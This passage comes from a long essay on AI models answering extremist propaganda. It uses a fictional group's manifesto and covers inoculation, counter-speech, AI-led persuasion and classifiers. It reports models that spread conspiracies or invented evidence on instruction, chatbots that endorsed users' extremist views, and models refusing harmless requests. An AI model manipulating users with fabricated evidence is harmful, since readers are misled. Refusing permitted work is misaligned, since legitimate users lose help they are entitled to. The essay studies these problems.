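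Before and after playing, everyone rated how manipulative they found six invented WhatsApp messages from recruiters. Afterwards the *Radicalise* players averaged 6.22 out of seven and the Tetris players 5.64, an effect size of 0.71. *Radicalise* players also got better at recognising which of several fictional people a recruiter might target (0.81). These effects can't be compared directly with Braddock's much smaller ones, because it is easier to teach people to recognise a trick they have just practised than to change what they think of a movement. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether anyone's underlying beliefs shifted, or whether a real recruiter would have found the players harder to recruit.

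The same group later took the approach to parts of Iraq that Islamic State had once held. In *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict*, Lavie-Driver and van der Linden (2025) describe the work as a success because people who role-played recruiters became better at recognising and resisting manipulation. Van der Linden helped to run the trial. The trial matters because its participants, unlike the British volunteers, had lived near a real recruiting organisation, but getting better at recognising manipulation does not necessarily mean they would refuse to join one.

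In an experiment with ethnic Russians in Germany, Lavie-Driver and van der Linden report that inoculation reduced participants' belief in Russian misinformation about the war in Ukraine but did not change their attitudes to the war itself. Someone could likewise learn that page three of the manifesto has no figures and still dislike the Velish.

The protection also fades. Lewandowsky and Yesilada did not measure how long it lasted, and Saleh and colleagues tested players immediately after the game. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested a different game, about misinformation in general, and found that the benefit had worn off after two months. It lasted at least three months in people who took repeated tests, which suggests that occasional reminders help. A study with many follow-up tests may therefore overstate how long the protection would last outside the laboratory.

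Another gap in Braddock's experiment, and in Lewandowsky and Yesilada's, is that everyone saw the propaganda. The experiments show that people warned in advance liked it less than people who weren't, but they don't compare either group with people who never saw it. If a tenant asks about rents and the assistant brings up the League to refute it, the relevant comparison is with a tenant who hears nothing about the League. Wolfowicz and colleagues found that a single exposure barely moves the average person, so there may be little to protect most readers from.

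In June 2026, Moreira de Carvalho, Ramos and colleagues published the plan for a fuller assessment, a systematic review titled *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*. They point out that extremist narratives are often partly true, as the League's is, which complicates any training that mainly teaches people to spot falsehoods.

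### Better judgement or more suspicion

If people rate a manipulative message as more manipulative after training, they may have learned to recognise manipulation, or they may have become suspicious of everything. Researchers can't tell which happened if they show people only manipulative messages.

Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a reader looks at 100 false posts and 100 true ones and flags those that seem false. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the reader tells the two kinds apart. Response bias, written *c*, measures how readily the reader flags anything at all. Both use *z*, a standard function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

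> d′ = z(share of false posts flagged) − z(share of true posts flagged)
>
> c = −½ × [z(share of false posts flagged) + z(share of true posts flagged)]

With the formulas written this way, a lower *c* means a reader who is quicker to call things false. The numbers below are invented.

| Reader | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Correct out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
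| After training that only adds suspicion | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After training that improves judgement | 75 | 10 | 165 | 1.96 | 0.30 |

The suspicious reader catches 20 more false posts but also rejects 20 more true ones, so the number of correct answers stays at 140. A researcher who counted only the false posts caught would conclude that this training worked better than the other kind, by 80 to 75.

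In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) re-analysed existing data on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games about misinformation. They argued that when the true and false items were comparable, the games did not help players tell them apart, and players just answered "false" more often to both. They concluded that the games "may even be counterproductive".

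New data supported the same conclusion. *Good News about Bad News* (2020), by Melisa Basol and colleagues, had reported an effect of 0.60 for the first of these games. Four teams then repeated the experiment with more true posts. All four found that the game reduced belief in false posts, but reduced belief in true posts as much or almost as much.

The criticism applies to the extremism experiments. All six WhatsApp messages in the *Radicalise* trial were manipulative, so the higher ratings could reflect general suspicion. The trial also included two fictional people who were not especially vulnerable to recruiters, and players did not rate them as any more vulnerable than before. That is some evidence against general suspicion, but it comes from only two easy cases. Braddock showed participants only propaganda. Lewandowsky and Yesilada showed each participant one extremist video and no honest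 one. They thought it unlikely that their animation had made people rate whatever they saw next more harshly, because Basol and colleagues had found better discernment, but that finding was in dispute two years later.

The inoculation researchers have since replied with a much larger study, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which applied the critics' method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. It also found no general shift towards calling things false, according to *Helping people spot misinformation*, an account of the dispute by the psychologist Stafford. The team includes Lewandowsky and van der Linden, who helped to develop these treatments, though that is no reason to dismiss the result. However, a separate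 analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people found that inoculation did not improve discrimination.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the test items, since almost any training will seem to help if the true posts are bland and the false ones lurid. The CI Global, which summarises research on communication, describes a later experiment in which *Bad News* players did get better at telling real information from posts that used the game's techniques. Short videos have also done fairly well. The CI Global's *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media* covers a field study on YouTube and experiments by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues that included neutral posts as well as manipulative ones. One of their videos was about scapegoating, which the League uses on page three.

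I think the larger analysis has made the strongest version of the criticism hard to sustain. Inoculation can improve judgement, but not reliably, and a test needs to include honest material to show whether it has. Some of the games' developers seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since they have added exercises in which players rate true and false posts and get feedback on both.

### Messages written by language models

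Researchers have begun to use language models to help write inoculation messages, which could let them answer a new rumour within hours. Mitchell Linegar and colleagues tested such messages in an experiment with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 American election. The messages reduced belief in specific election myths for at least a week. Those myths were claims of fact, which are easier to refute than a movement's account of who its enemies are.

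A chatbot can also deliver the training. A trial in Jordan, which began with 2,851 people, tested a WhatsApp game about health misinformation. Players got better at detecting misleading headlines and were less willing to share them. But a shortened version of the game increased scepticism in general, which is the problem that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham described. Brevity may be part of the cause, which would be a concern for assistants because their warnings are usually a sentence or two.

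Two papers apply inoculation to language models instead of people. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tests, under eleven conditions, whether short warnings and examples change how credible models find misinformation. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) aims to help models detect disinformation. The threat is a notice that a text may hide malicious intent, and the refutation is a model's own analysis of that intent. This could help an assistant that has to read the League's website before explaining it, but evidence that a model labels texts better doesn't show how a teenager will react to them.

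### What an assistant can use

A warning alone isn't inoculation. Lewandowsky and Yesilada discuss an experiment with 2,683 people in which a "true" or "false" label worked less well before a headline than after it. They object that the experiment didn't test inoculation, because a label doesn't refute anything. The same objection applies to the diluted answer the parent received in the first section. If the assistant warns the parent, it should also explain how page three works and why it is wrong.

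The experiments support naming the technique as well as answering the claim. The parent can't know what the League will publish next, but can learn to ask about missing figures. The specific refutation still matters, partly because the messages behind Braddock's results included one, and partly because a reader who hears only that the manifesto "uses scapegoating" has again been given just a label.

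The dispute over suspicion suggests that the assistant should also say what is true in the document, which the original theory doesn't emphasise. It can confirm that the rents and waiting lists on the first two pages are right, then show where on page three the claims are no longer supported by evidence. That gives the reader practice in telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Casting doubt on the whole document might make the reader less likely to believe the League, but also less likely to believe the housing statistics that refute it.

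The sample can be very weak. Lewandowsky and Yesilada's animation contained no extremist material, and the Anti-Ice Freedom Front is a joke group. So an assistant trying to protect a reader doesn't need to quote the manifesto's most persuasive lines, and a short paraphrase will usually do. The evidence offers little reassurance about a full translation, because six pages of fluent English are not a weakened sample, even with a paragraph of criticism at the top.

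How much of this an assistant should do depends on who is asking. The teacher's situation is closest to the experiments, because the pupils haven't read the manifesto but may well come across it. Even there the evidence is thin, since Lewandowsky and Yesilada found surprisingly little inoculation research on people below college age. The teacher could also make the exercise active by asking the assistant for one sound and one misleading paragraph about housing and letting the pupils work out which is which.

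The researcher and the moderator don't need protecting. They asked for the text and probably know more about such movements than most people, so a warning about manipulation could insult them, and it could also backfire. Saleh and colleagues cast the player as the recruiter partly because people resist a lesson when they feel targeted or patronised. Braddock wanted to direct this reactance at the propagandist, but an assistant that lectures its users may turn it on itself.

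For many other users, the answer comes too late to be inoculation in the strict sense, because someone who pastes in a manifesto has usually read it. The experiments put the warning before the propaganda, which matters for how an assistant orders its answer. One experiment on anti-vaccine conspiracy theories found that inoculation worked better than a rebuttal given afterwards, though Lewandowsky and Yesilada consider the general question unsettled. The answer might still prepare these users for propaganda they read later.

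Most participants weren't sympathisers either. Only 4.2% of Lewandowsky and Yesilada's sample were Muslim, so the Islamist video probably had little appeal for most of them, and even untrained participants rated the two videos as fairly unreliable. According to *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, inoculation is meant for people who already hold the preferred view or are undecided. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden say that it may work less well on people who are already radicalised, although some researchers are exploring a "therapeutic" version for them. Braddock told On the Media, in *Neutralizing Hateful Propaganda*, that preventing someone from becoming a violent extremist is much easier than bringing them back. A user who already half believes page three therefore needs a conversation with the assistant about that belief and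 the reasons for it, rather than inoculation.

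## Counter-speech: answering people who already half believe it

Counter-speech means answering hateful or extremist speech instead of removing it. Unlike inoculation, it comes after the propaganda, when the speaker is addressing someone who has repeated a claim or begun to believe it, often with other people watching. That person is harder to persuade because they now have a view to defend.

According to *Echoes of Norms* (2026), early work on Twitter identified eight forms of counter-speech, including factual correction, warnings of consequences and humour. Suppose someone posts the Orrin League's slogan, "The Velish took your home". A reply could correct the facts by saying that the Velish rent one home in fifty, appeal to empathy by describing how it feels for a Velish family to read the post, or warn the writer that their employer can read it too. It could also offer another explanation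 for the grievance, agreeing that the waiting list is far too long but explaining that the region has built too few homes. This last approach takes more room than a tweet allows, so most of the evidence on it comes from longer texts and videos.

### Replies to strangers on Twitter

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of reply on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. Of these users, 259 got a message about how much such language hurts the people it describes, 269 got a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet, and 284 got a funny animal picture with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting". The other 538 got no reply.

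Only empathy had a consistent effect. Over the next four weeks, users in the empathy group sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group (0.10 standard deviations), and they were more likely to delete the original tweet (0.21 standard deviations). Neither result quite reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance after an adjustment for testing several outcomes at once, though a joint test across the outcomes did. These users also sent about 92 fewer tweets in total, so the reply may have led some of them to tweet less without making them less hostile.

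*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, covered 2,102 tweets. Some replies asked the user to see things from the minority's side, for example by remembering what it was like to be attacked online. Others only expressed disapproval. The first kind led to more deletions, and the tweets that received it got fewer than half as many likes as those in the control group, partly because a deleted tweet can't collect any. But the share of xenophobic tweets that users sent over the next four weeks did not clearly fall. Someone who deletes a tweet may have had second thoughts, or may just not want others to see it.

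In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) describe an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content. Some received a stock reply that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. Others received a reply of the same kind that Llama 3, Meta's language model, had tailored to their post. The stock warning worked best, and users who received it made about one fewer hateful post over two weeks than the control group, which averaged nine. Tailored warnings led to more hateful posts than stock warnings, and tailored appeals to empathy led to more toxic language than stock appeals.

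The three experiments disagree most clearly on deletions:

| Experiment | Reply | Change in deletions against no reply (percentage points) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Empathy | +8.4 | Only before adjustment |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Warning, humour | No clear effect | No |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Minority's perspective | +3.6 | Yes |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Disapproval | +1.5 | No |
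| Bär and colleagues | Stock empathy | −3.2 | Just missed |
| Bär and colleagues | AI-written empathy | −3.4 | Yes |
| Bär and colleagues | Stock warning | +0.6 | No |
| Bär and colleagues | AI-written warning | −1.9 | No |

Empathy was the best strategy in the first experiment but the worst in the third. The stock empathetic reply did almost as badly as the AI-written one, so the use of a model can't fully explain the result. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile in the meantime and that its users had less to fear from being abusive.

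The evidence that AI replies backfire is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis, four reached the 5% threshold, one of them in favour of the stock warning, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. Still, tailoring gave no visible benefit in the experiment. A later paper, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), is more hopeful, as its title indicates. It tailored replies using people's earlier comments on Reddit.

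Ordinary disagreement may work about as well as any of these strategies. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and found that the least hate followed when people gave their opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. However, the replies were not randomly assigned, and people may be more willing to speak plainly in discussions that are already calm.

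### Why pushing can backfire

Counter-speech can also provoke reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in the 1960s. People want to make up their own minds, and if they sense that someone is trying to take that freedom away, they may assert it by clinging to the view they have been told to give up, even when the advice is good. A reply's tone and setting therefore matter as much as its content.

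A stranger's uninvited public reply is very likely to provoke reactance, because backing down would mean losing face. In the follow-up experiment, Gennaro and colleagues counted 418 responses to their messages. Thirteen were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had sent the reply. Some of those users would probably have continued the abuse anyway. Bär and colleagues suggest that tailored replies are easier to recognise as AI-written, and that users who notice may feel deceived. This is a guess, because they didn't ask users what they thought.

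### Counter-narratives and violent intent

A counter-narrative challenges the story a movement tells about itself and its enemies. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, mainly of university and school students. In 11 randomised trials, counter-narratives reduced risk factors such as hostility towards another group by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). In seven weaker studies, which only compared the same people before and after, risk factors barely changed (0.05). Alternative accounts worked about as well (0.39) as stories showing members of the disliked group in a good light (0.40).

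Three of the studies measured what Carthy and colleagues class as intent to act violently, and none found an effect. They call this evidence inconclusive because there is so little of it. The measures were also loose. One study asked people whether they supported American military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked whether they agreed with extremist statements. Answers to these questions are weak evidence of whether someone would commit violence. Counter-narratives can apparently make people a little less hostile, but the review gives no reason to think they stop attacks.

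In one trial that appeared to backfire, viewers watched film and television clips in which Muslim characters helped other people, and the measured stigma against Muslims rose by 1.68 standard deviations, a very large effect. But one of the questions was whether "most people" would think less of a Muslim, so the clips may have made viewers more aware of other people's prejudice. The same viewers became less likely to see Muslims as a threat to their safety. In a similar trial, Israelis read about Poles who had helped Jews during the Holocaust and then met one of the helpers. Afterwards they saw Poles as more like themselves. Carthy and colleagues suspect the meeting may have mattered more than the stories.

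### Conversations with a language model

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to MIT Sloan, each person first explained a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The model summarised the belief, then argued against it, adapting to that person's reasons. Many psychologists had thought that facts could do little against conspiracy theories, because believing in them meets a psychological need, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the facts had been too general.

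*Just the facts* tested eight versions of such conversations on 1,297 people to find out why they work, and most still reduced belief. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues write in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the facts seem to produce most of the effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to theories about unfolding events in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

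The experiment by Rabb and colleagues comes closest to testing propaganda like the League's, because it studied antisemitic conspiracy theories, which also blame a minority. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which was instructed to argue against the belief. Others talked with the same model about working from home. A third group only read a notice saying that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

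On a 100-point scale, the conversation lowered confidence in the belief by 13 points more than the chat about working from home, and by 9 points more than the notice. The notice, which gave no reasons, therefore lowered it by about 4 points more than the chat did. People had many different reasons for their beliefs. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% came from only one person each. A conversation can answer all of these claims, which a leaflet can't do.

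Average confidence among those who discussed their belief fell from 82 to 67, so most of them probably still thought it more likely true than false. About five weeks later it was 70, but confidence had also declined in the control group, and the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained. The conversation had less effect on the most committed believers. On average it did not change how favourably people viewed Jews, but among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable, ratings rose by 7 points more than in the control group. This modest improvement was no longer detectable in a simpler analysis of the follow-up survey.

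These results look much better than those from Twitter. This may be because the participants had agreed to take part in a study, talked in private, and were asked for their reasons before the model gave counterarguments. But the researchers measured what people said they believed, while the Twitter experiments measured what people did next. None of the conversations was designed to get anyone to leave a violent movement, and Rabb and colleagues point out that believers must first be willing to talk to the chatbot.

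### Models can argue for the conspiracy too

The same method can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which makes them a fairly good match for someone who half believes the League. A model then argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, the model was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions.

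Participants in that first experiment rated the model that misled them as more collaborative and its arguments as better. This is worrying for a developer who judges answers by user satisfaction, although a pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite pattern in participants' ratings.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for the theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. Sometimes the model tried to defend the theory with true facts and ended up refuting it. The 4.6-point rise matters here because a model can mislead people by selecting which accurate claims to present. The League does this on the first two pages of its manifesto. An assistant could do it by accident if it confirmed the rent figures and said nothing more.

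In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly went along and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, although most of the developers tested here had not done so.

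A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, at least in the short term, and belief fell below where it had started. Hearing the case against a theory also made people much less willing to post in its favour, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post.

### When a user says the League "has a point"

Suppose a user has been on the housing waiting list for six years and tells an assistant that the Orrin League "has a point" about housing. The user may have accepted the whole manifesto, or may mean only the first two pages, which are mostly right. The assistant could refuse:

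> I can't discuss extremist organisations. For help with housing, please contact your local council.

The user learns nothing about the Velish from this. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) rated about 1,800 replies from ten chatbots to users who expressed grievances or extremist views. On a scale from 1 (no risk) to 5, replies that refused to continue averaged 1.6, vague or evasive replies averaged 1.9, and replies that rejected the harmful claim and gave detailed guidance averaged 1.2. These ratings are analysts' judgements of the text and don't measure what happened to anyone. The criteria also favour replies that reject the claim, since a reply had to discourage harm or reject the user's premises to count as clearly safe.

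Alternatively, the assistant could lecture:

> The Orrin League is a hateful organisation, and repeating its rhetoric causes harm. Please consider how a Velish person would feel if they read your message.

But the reply accuses the user of bigotry when they had mentioned only housing, which is likely to provoke reactance. Like the notice in the antisemitism experiment, it also condemns the belief without giving any reason to think it false. The appeal to empathy might help, but the Twitter experiments give little reason to rely on it.

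A better answer starts with what the user said:

> Six years is a long time to wait, and the League's figures on rents and waiting lists are mostly right. But it's wrong about the cause, which is that the region has too few homes. The Velish rent one home in fifty, so if they all left, the list would be nearly as long. Banning them from renting or owning homes, as the League wants, wouldn't build any more. Which part of its argument seemed right to you?

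Here the assistant accepts the part that is true, corrects the false cause and supplies a better one. It also states the League's demand, which someone who had read only the first two pages might not know. It ends with a question that invites the user's own reasons, as Costello and colleagues did in 2024, and leaves the user free to say they meant only the rents.

The assistant has to sympathise with the user about the six-year wait without accepting the League's explanation for it. Dukić and colleagues found that chatbots simply agreed with users in 25% of replies at the stage of curiosity and grievance, and in 14% once users openly held extremist views. These figures exclude Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab that encouraged extremism in most of its replies. A user who says the League "has a point" is at the earlier stage, where a chatbot is more likely to agree and inadvertently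 endorse the League's explanation.

The first message gives no reason to mention exit support, meaning services that help people leave extremist movements. Offering it to someone who has complained about a waiting list would be insulting. But suppose the user then writes that the man who burned the hostel at least did something, and that League members are the only people who still call. Praise for violence and growing isolation are both reasons to mention it:

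> He could have killed people, and the waiting list is no shorter. Are you thinking of doing something like that? It sounds as though the League has been there for you when other people weren't, which can make it hard to step back. Some services help people leave groups like this, and you can talk to one before you've decided anything. I can help you look for one near you.

If the user describes a plan, the conversation becomes an emergency, and the safety of the people in the hostel comes first. Blocking the account may not protect them, and it ends the only conversation in which someone is arguing against the plan. Dukić and colleagues cite the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police, and the block didn't prevent the attacker from using other models.

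A new tool may improve referrals, but there are no results yet. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes the tool, which is being developed in New Zealand and would direct ChatGPT users who show violent extremist tendencies to support from people and a chatbot. The contractor is in talks with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that began after the 2019 attack, and the contractor's founder told Firstpost that the system would draw on expert input.

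An assistant also has to keep doing this throughout the conversation. Dukić and colleagues found that average risk, excluding Arya, rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi, a companion chatbot, sometimes began by rejecting an extremist claim and ended by adopting it. Claude was the only model tested that consistently calmed the conversation.

### Whether to change a mind unasked

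The user with the six-year wait never asked the assistant to change their mind. One argument for trying anyway is that the user's mistake would harm the Velish, who aren't part of the conversation. An assistant that confirms the rent figures and says no more also influences the user, because its silence makes page three look sound. And few other methods of reducing prejudice take as few resources as a short conversation. Dukić and colleagues think chatbots could help prevent extremism if human practitioners are involved and someone independent evaluates the results.

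The first objection is about consent, because people in the experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and someone who mentions the League while asking about housing has not. The persuasion also works in whichever direction the model's owner chooses. Costello and colleagues found in 2026 that people who trusted AI more were easier to move both towards the truth and away from it. A government that called its critics extremists could ask for the same persuasion to be used on them.

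An analyst writing for GNET warns that people don't notice a chatbot's influence on beliefs they form while talking to it, because those beliefs feel like their own. The warning is about radicalisation, but it would apply equally to beliefs planted by a well-meaning assistant. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* raises a related concern about using people's past comments to tailor arguments. It recommends disclosing that an AI is involved, limiting profiling, and letting people opt out.

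Much of this dispute is about methods, and it becomes easier if we separate correcting a claim from campaigning against it. The user said that the League has a point, and to reply honestly, the assistant has to say which part is right and which is wrong, which doesn't require a persuasion strategy. It can give its reasons once, openly, and accept that the user may disagree. It shouldn't use what it knows about the user's loneliness to make the argument more effective, or bring up the Velish again when the user next asks for a recipe. Openness also has a practical advantage, since Rabb and colleagues worry that believers could see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

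If the user praises the arson, the assistant can justifiably be more persistent, because other people's lives may be at risk. It can return to the subject even if the user would rather drop it, but it should say why.

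## Telling analysis from promotion when the user cannot be verified

A user who praises an arsonist gives the assistant some evidence of their intent. Most users reveal much less. They paste in a text such as the Orrin League's manifesto and type "Summarise this". The assistant can't check who they are, so its decision about how to respond applies to everyone who sends the same message.

### How much each signal is worth

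A signal is useful only if promoters, meaning people who want to spread the League's message, send it more or less often than other users do. Even a reassuring signal is no help if both groups send it equally often, so its value depends largely on how easily a promoter can fake it.

The task and the form of the output are the hardest signals to fake, because users get what they ask for. A League member who poses as a moderator and asks which rule page five breaks will get a label and a reason, which are of little use for recruiting. They would have to ask for a leaflet to get one. Even if they call it a class exercise or a scene in a novel, the request still describes a persuasive text, addressed to recruits, with no attribution.

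A stated purpose is easy to fake. Honest researchers often don't mention their work, while a promoter who has just been refused has good reason to invent a research project. The stated purpose may also have little effect on whether a model helps. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) describes an experiment that changed one feature of a request at a time. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving a document lowered refusals only from 44% to 41%, which could be chance. When the user asked whether an action was acceptable instead of asking for help with it, refusals rose from 52% to 88%, though some of that rise may just be models answering "no" to the question. Even so, the models reacted much more to what the user asked for than to the stated reason.

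Stating a purpose can even count against an honest user. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small models, of the kind an office can run on its own computers, refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts began with claims of authority the models couldn't check. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so it looks more like a result of uneven training than a considered response to possible liars. Larger models may behave differently, but a lawyer working on the hostel fire could get a worse answer by saying so.

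Earlier turns in the conversation take more effort to fake. Someone who has spent an hour comparing the League with older movements is probably a researcher, and a promoter can imitate that only by doing some of the research. Hostile remarks are better evidence, since few people call the Velish vermin unless they mean it (novelists and people testing the model are the main exceptions). But many conversations consist of a single message, so the assistant often has no earlier turns to go on.

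Someone using an ordinary chat app usually can't change the system prompt. If the prompt comes from a moderation company, most of the people sending manifestos through its product are moderators. But anyone who pays for developer access can write a prompt about a university that doesn't exist, and the model can't check it, though the AI company can close the developer's account. Text in a user's message that looks like a system prompt deserves no more trust than the rest of the message.

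An assistant mostly has to guess a user's age from mentions of homework or from the product itself. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 notes that Anthropic's consumer app is only for adults, and OpenAI lets some of its rules vary with the user's age. Children often claim to be older, but adults gain little by claiming to be younger, because they would get a more careful answer. An assistant can therefore usually believe a user who claims to be fourteen, but should be warier of one who claims to be eighteen. People rarely fake other signals that call for caution either, so an assistant can usually trust those too. A fourteen-year-old still needs to know what the League wants and where its argument fails, though the answer should perhaps include fewer quotations.

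### Weighing the possible senders

Since none of these signals settles who is asking, the assistant needs a rule that works without knowing. One such rule is to choose the answer with the highest expected value:

> value of an answer = the sum, over all types of sender, of (that type's share of senders) × (benefit − harm when that type gets the answer)

The harm includes harm to the Velish, but only what the answer itself adds.

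Suppose 10,000 people ask for a summary of the manifesto, and 50 of them are promoters. A filter that blocks 80% of the promoters and 20% of everyone else would block 40 promoters and 1,990 other people, so about 98% of the people it blocks would not be promoters. This happens even though the filter is four times as likely to block a promoter as anyone else, because the others outnumber the promoters by 199 to 1.

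The filter is worth having only if the harm an average promoter would do with the summary is at least about 50 times the benefit to an ordinary user (1,990 divided by 40). That is unlikely for a summary that attributes every claim to the League, especially since the promoter already has the manifesto.

In the table, where one unit is the benefit an ordinary user gets from a good summary, a promoter does 10 units of harm with an attributed summary and 300 with a polished recruitment leaflet. People with good reasons to want a leaflet, such as the teacher, get one unit of benefit from it. An explanation of how such leaflets work gives them 0.7 units and lets a promoter do one unit of harm.

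| Answer | Total benefit | Total harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed summary for everyone | 9,950 | 500 | 9,450 |
| Attributed summary, with the filter | 7,960 | 100 | 7,860 |
| Leaflet for everyone | 9,950 | 15,000 | −5,050 |
| Leaflet, with the filter | 7,960 | 3,000 | 4,960 |
| Explanation of leaflets for everyone | 6,965 | 50 | 6,915 |

For the summary, helping everyone without a filter is best. Writing the leaflet for everyone does more harm than good, and the filter only partly solves the problem because ten promoters still get through. Offering the explanation instead works better than writing the leaflet with or without the filter, although it gives the teacher less.

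The table keeps the share of promoters at 0.5% throughout, but in practice the share would be higher among people who ask for a leaflet. If promoters were 20 times as likely as others to ask for one, they would make about 9% of those requests, and the case against writing one would be even stronger.

The rule is weak because nobody has measured these benefits and harms. A developer who thinks a summary could help to inspire a murder will put in a much larger number than 10, and little evidence exists to correct it. The rule also adds everything up, so small conveniences for thousands of users can outweigh a serious harm to a few Velish families. A developer may reasonably refuse that trade and ban recruitment leaflets outright. The rule is most useful for showing which guesses affect the decision. For the summary, the assistant could be wrong about the share of promoters by a factor of ten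 and still be right to help.

Filtering for something rare is difficult. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used human labels for 540,000 tweets from a single day to estimate that 0.29% of all tweets were hateful. None of the automated systems they tested, including OpenAI's late-2025 model GPT-5.1, could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging a great many harmless ones. Older classifiers still placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, so they could help human moderators decide what to read first.

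An assistant's developer could likewise use a filter to pick conversations for human review instead of having the assistant refuse on the spot. That would spare most of the 1,990 a pointless refusal, but strangers would read some of their conversations.

### When classifiers mistake mention for use

In the example, the filter wrongly flags ordinary users at random. Real filters make more mistakes about some people than others, and they have often flagged people who repeat hateful language to oppose it.

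The best-known test of this is now mainly of historical interest. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful or false statements with replies that repeated some of their words to refute them. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 made fewer errors overall, but it still mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to detect hate speech or misinformation directly, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of the replies, which would have been deleted on a platform that removed everything the model flagged.

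Quotation marks made errors more likely, even though they are the usual sign of mention. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. The gap was similar for replies to hate, though there were too few examples to be sure. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people tend to quote the harshest language word for word. The flagging rate also varied with the target of the hate. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies to hatred of Jews, but under 1% of those to hatred of migrants.

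The errors were fairly easy to reduce. The researchers explained the distinction in the prompt, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. It then wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the replies to hate, and the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

Newer models do better on clear cases. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests models on pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, that contain the same slur. In one pair, the first sentence reports that someone called a woman the slur, and the second says that calling her that is wrong. A current frontier model labelled all 416 test sentences correctly, while the best of the simpler classifiers got 68% of the counter-speech right.

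Yadav and Bhardwaj call the perfect score an optimistic ceiling, because the model had already been exposed to the test's design. The labels are also debatable. The test labels "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic, although the sentence only reports the word. By that standard, a neutral news report would also be flagged, as would the summary the researcher wants.

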